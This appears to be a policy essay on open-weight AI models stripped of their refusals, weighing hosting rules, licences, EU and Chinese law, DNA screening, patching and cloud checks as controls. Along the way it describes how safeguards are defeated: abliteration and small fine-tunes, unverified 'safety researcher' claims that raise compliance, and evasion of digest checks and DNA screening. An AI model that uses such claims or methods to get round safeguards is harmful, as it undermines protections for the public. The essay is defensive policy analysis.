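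The test also found a weakness that users can exploit without tampering with the model. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2 per cent of the time, while those who said, without proof, that they were safety researchers got one 16.9 per cent of the time. Refusals that depend this much on an unverified claim are a poor defence, even in the official weights.

Tech Against Terrorism says its benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. A confident-sounding list of 18 points may be wrong, or no better than a web search. The group found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one chatbot made by a self-described Nazi. He had given a persona to a model stripped of its safeguards and sold access for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes.

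That seems to conflict with the group's incident tracker, which ENTER.CO reports lists more than 30 real attacks or plots in which an AI tool gave operational help, with more than 70 deaths. The most likely explanation is that the tracker covers AI tools of every kind, while the statement about missing evidence concerns the models in the study. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring for stripped models, because someone who runs one at home leaves no logs with any company. Investigators would probably learn of its use only by examining the person's computer.

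### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site can remove a stripped model, hide it from search results, or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. The National quotes Tech Against Terrorism as asking for both hiding and identity checks when a modified copy fails an independent test. CBS News describes the group's proposal as a ban on stripped models in public repositories, which would go further.

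Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but not every model without refusals. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that had been stripped of its refusals and whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other stripped models on the site in November, one of which required users to accept conditions first. He also found that other people's models advertised offensive uses. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed the GLM-5.3 model and not the others.

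Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that the company moderates its site continuously and that the benchmark is one welcome signal among many. He objected that some of the recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also said that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because refusals can block useful work, such as Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its servers.

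He is right that removing refusals has legitimate uses, and a rule against every stripped model would hurt defenders and researchers. The argument is weaker against identity checks, which would let defenders and researchers keep their access. The argument is weaker still for models that people openly market for attacks, because the site's existing policy appears to cover them.

Removing modified copies would have a limited effect, because free tools can strip the safeguards from a small model in minutes. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals can do this themselves, but sees distributing the results to everyone as different. The difference is greatest for large models, which take more equipment to modify and run.

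Companies that run stripped models for their customers remove this obstacle too. Abliteration.ai sells access to stripped models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company presents the service as a tool for defenders who need to imitate attackers. It offers a moderation layer that customers configure themselves, but had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article was published. A service like this can check its customers, keep logs and close accounts, so it could restore several controls lost when a model is handed over, if the company chooses to or the law requires it.

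### Licences

A developer can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. Some licences for open weights do this, including Meta's for Llama, but many popular ones do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the widely used Apache 2.0 licence grants rights too broad to allow limits on downstream use. A separate list of forbidden uses published alongside that licence may be unenforceable. In that study, 17.8 per cent of the models had custom licences with use restrictions, and another 3.4 per cent, Google's Gemma models, had a separate use policy.

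Licence restrictions set at release often disappear later. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from 364,000 datasets through 1.6 million models to 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped the model's restrictions by choosing a more permissive licence. Only 0.4 per cent of obligations specific to machine learning survived in the software projects. The researchers think people treat models like ordinary software libraries, so much of this is probably carelessness. The researchers also built a program that could suggest a compliant licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications.

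At each further step, somebody may fail to pass on the terms. If 80 per cent of derivatives keep a restriction at each step, only about half still have it after three steps (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The person at the end of the chain may break the original licence without having seen it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) therefore advises rights holders who need compliance to add contracts or restricted access rather than rely on a label that others are supposed to copy.

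A licence may well influence the travel company, which is identifiable and has reason to avoid a lawsuit, but it will not deter someone planning a crime. It can still give a developer grounds to demand that a known company stop selling a version with its safeguards removed.

### When a modifier takes on the developer's duties

The law can place duties on people who modify a model whether or not they accept a licence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, among other duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt them from these duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model took about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above this threshold.

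The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. As an indicative test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For the example model, that is

1.02 × 10²⁵ / 3 = 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, about as many as in the longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/19,000 of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would require training the model on another 5.7 trillion tokens.

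The rule sensibly spares small companies from a frontier developer's paperwork. But it uses the amount of computing as a stand-in for how much a model has changed, which works badly for safeguards. Training on ten examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals, and abliteration requires no training. Someone who publishes a copy of the example model with its refusals removed would therefore not become its provider under this test, although the copy may be far more dangerous.

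Other parts of the Act still apply to the travel company. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, however little it has changed the model. That duty doesn't require the company to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

Chinese rules apply to the service instead. Under measures in force since August 2023, whoever offers a generative AI service to the public in China is responsible for it, even if the service uses another company's model. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a technical document that sets test thresholds for these services. A service should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

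If the travel company were in China, it would therefore have to test the product it actually offers, which is much closer to the re-check described earlier than anything the EU's threshold triggers. But the questions the product must refuse cover politically forbidden subjects as well as dangerous ones, so a good result does not measure safety in the sense used here. The rules also do not apply to someone who runs a private copy for personal use.

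For people who publish weights, TC260 relies more on cooperation. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for preventing misuse. These recommendations are voluntary, but they could cover hosting sites, which the EU's test for modifiers does not.

### Screening DNA orders

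Controls outside the model keep working no matter how much an attacker has modified it. For certain biological weapons, one such control is screening orders for custom-made DNA, where suppliers check both the customer and the requested sequence.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen their orders, has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of world capacity. An attacker's chance of being screened may be lower than that, because attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. They could also avoid suppliers by using small machines that make DNA in their own laboratory.

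Screening can also fail where it exists. In a 2024 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. Even after their makers improved them, the programs missed about 3 per cent of the rewritten toxins most likely to work. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a supplier can update its control after such a finding, and the update protects against every existing copy of every model.

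Legal requirements have been patchy. A 2024 US framework required federally funded buyers to use suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. A duty on all suppliers would do more than one on publicly funded buyers because it would also cover the customers that screening is mainly meant to catch.

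DNA screening does not help against many of the attacks in Tech Against Terrorism's test, such as driving a vehicle into a crowd. It applies to one row of the hazard worksheet, and only when the attacker has to order DNA.

### Repairing software before attackers reach it

The closest equivalent for cyberattacks is to repair the software that a model might help to attack. Stokel-Walker reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. Someone who runs a private copy can keep trying, because nobody can cut off their access by closing an account. If the attempts were independent, 20 would give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88²⁰), though real attempts are not fully independent.

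These were known vulnerabilities, so such an attack would generally fail against a user who had installed the patch. Giving defenders early access to a model, as in a staged release, helps them find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it. But a published patch also shows attackers where the weakness was, and they can use a model to study it. Users who install updates promptly become safer, but those who wait may be in more danger than before. Some hospital and industrial equipment rarely or never gets updates.

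The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses part of this. Since September 2026, manufacturers of connected products have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. The Act cannot make customers install updates, and it mostly does not cover products sold before the December 2027 duties begin.

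### Checks by computing providers

Large models require expensive chips, which many people rent from cloud companies. These companies can verify their customers' identities, refuse those with a history of abuse, and keep records for investigators. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, and the department had not finalized it when the administration changed a year later.

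Such checks are better suited to detecting frontier training than tampering. Fine-tuning the example model on 300 million tokens costs less than $400 in chip rent, and a cluster of 20 chips could finish it in a little over six hours. A provider that looked only for training runs above 10²⁵ operations would miss this job, because that threshold is about 56,000 times the computation the job requires. If the provider lowered the threshold enough to detect it, it would also flag a great many ordinary customers.

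A provider could instead compare the files its customers load with the digests of known stripped models, but changing one weight gives a file a new digest. Fingerprints would be harder to evade, but they would require the provider to inspect its customers' private files. Hospitals and companies often rent their own machines to avoid that kind of inspection. Identity checks are less intrusive and may discourage a criminal who needs a large cluster. But the quantised version of the example model runs on a single chip, so a group can avoid the provider altogether by buying one.
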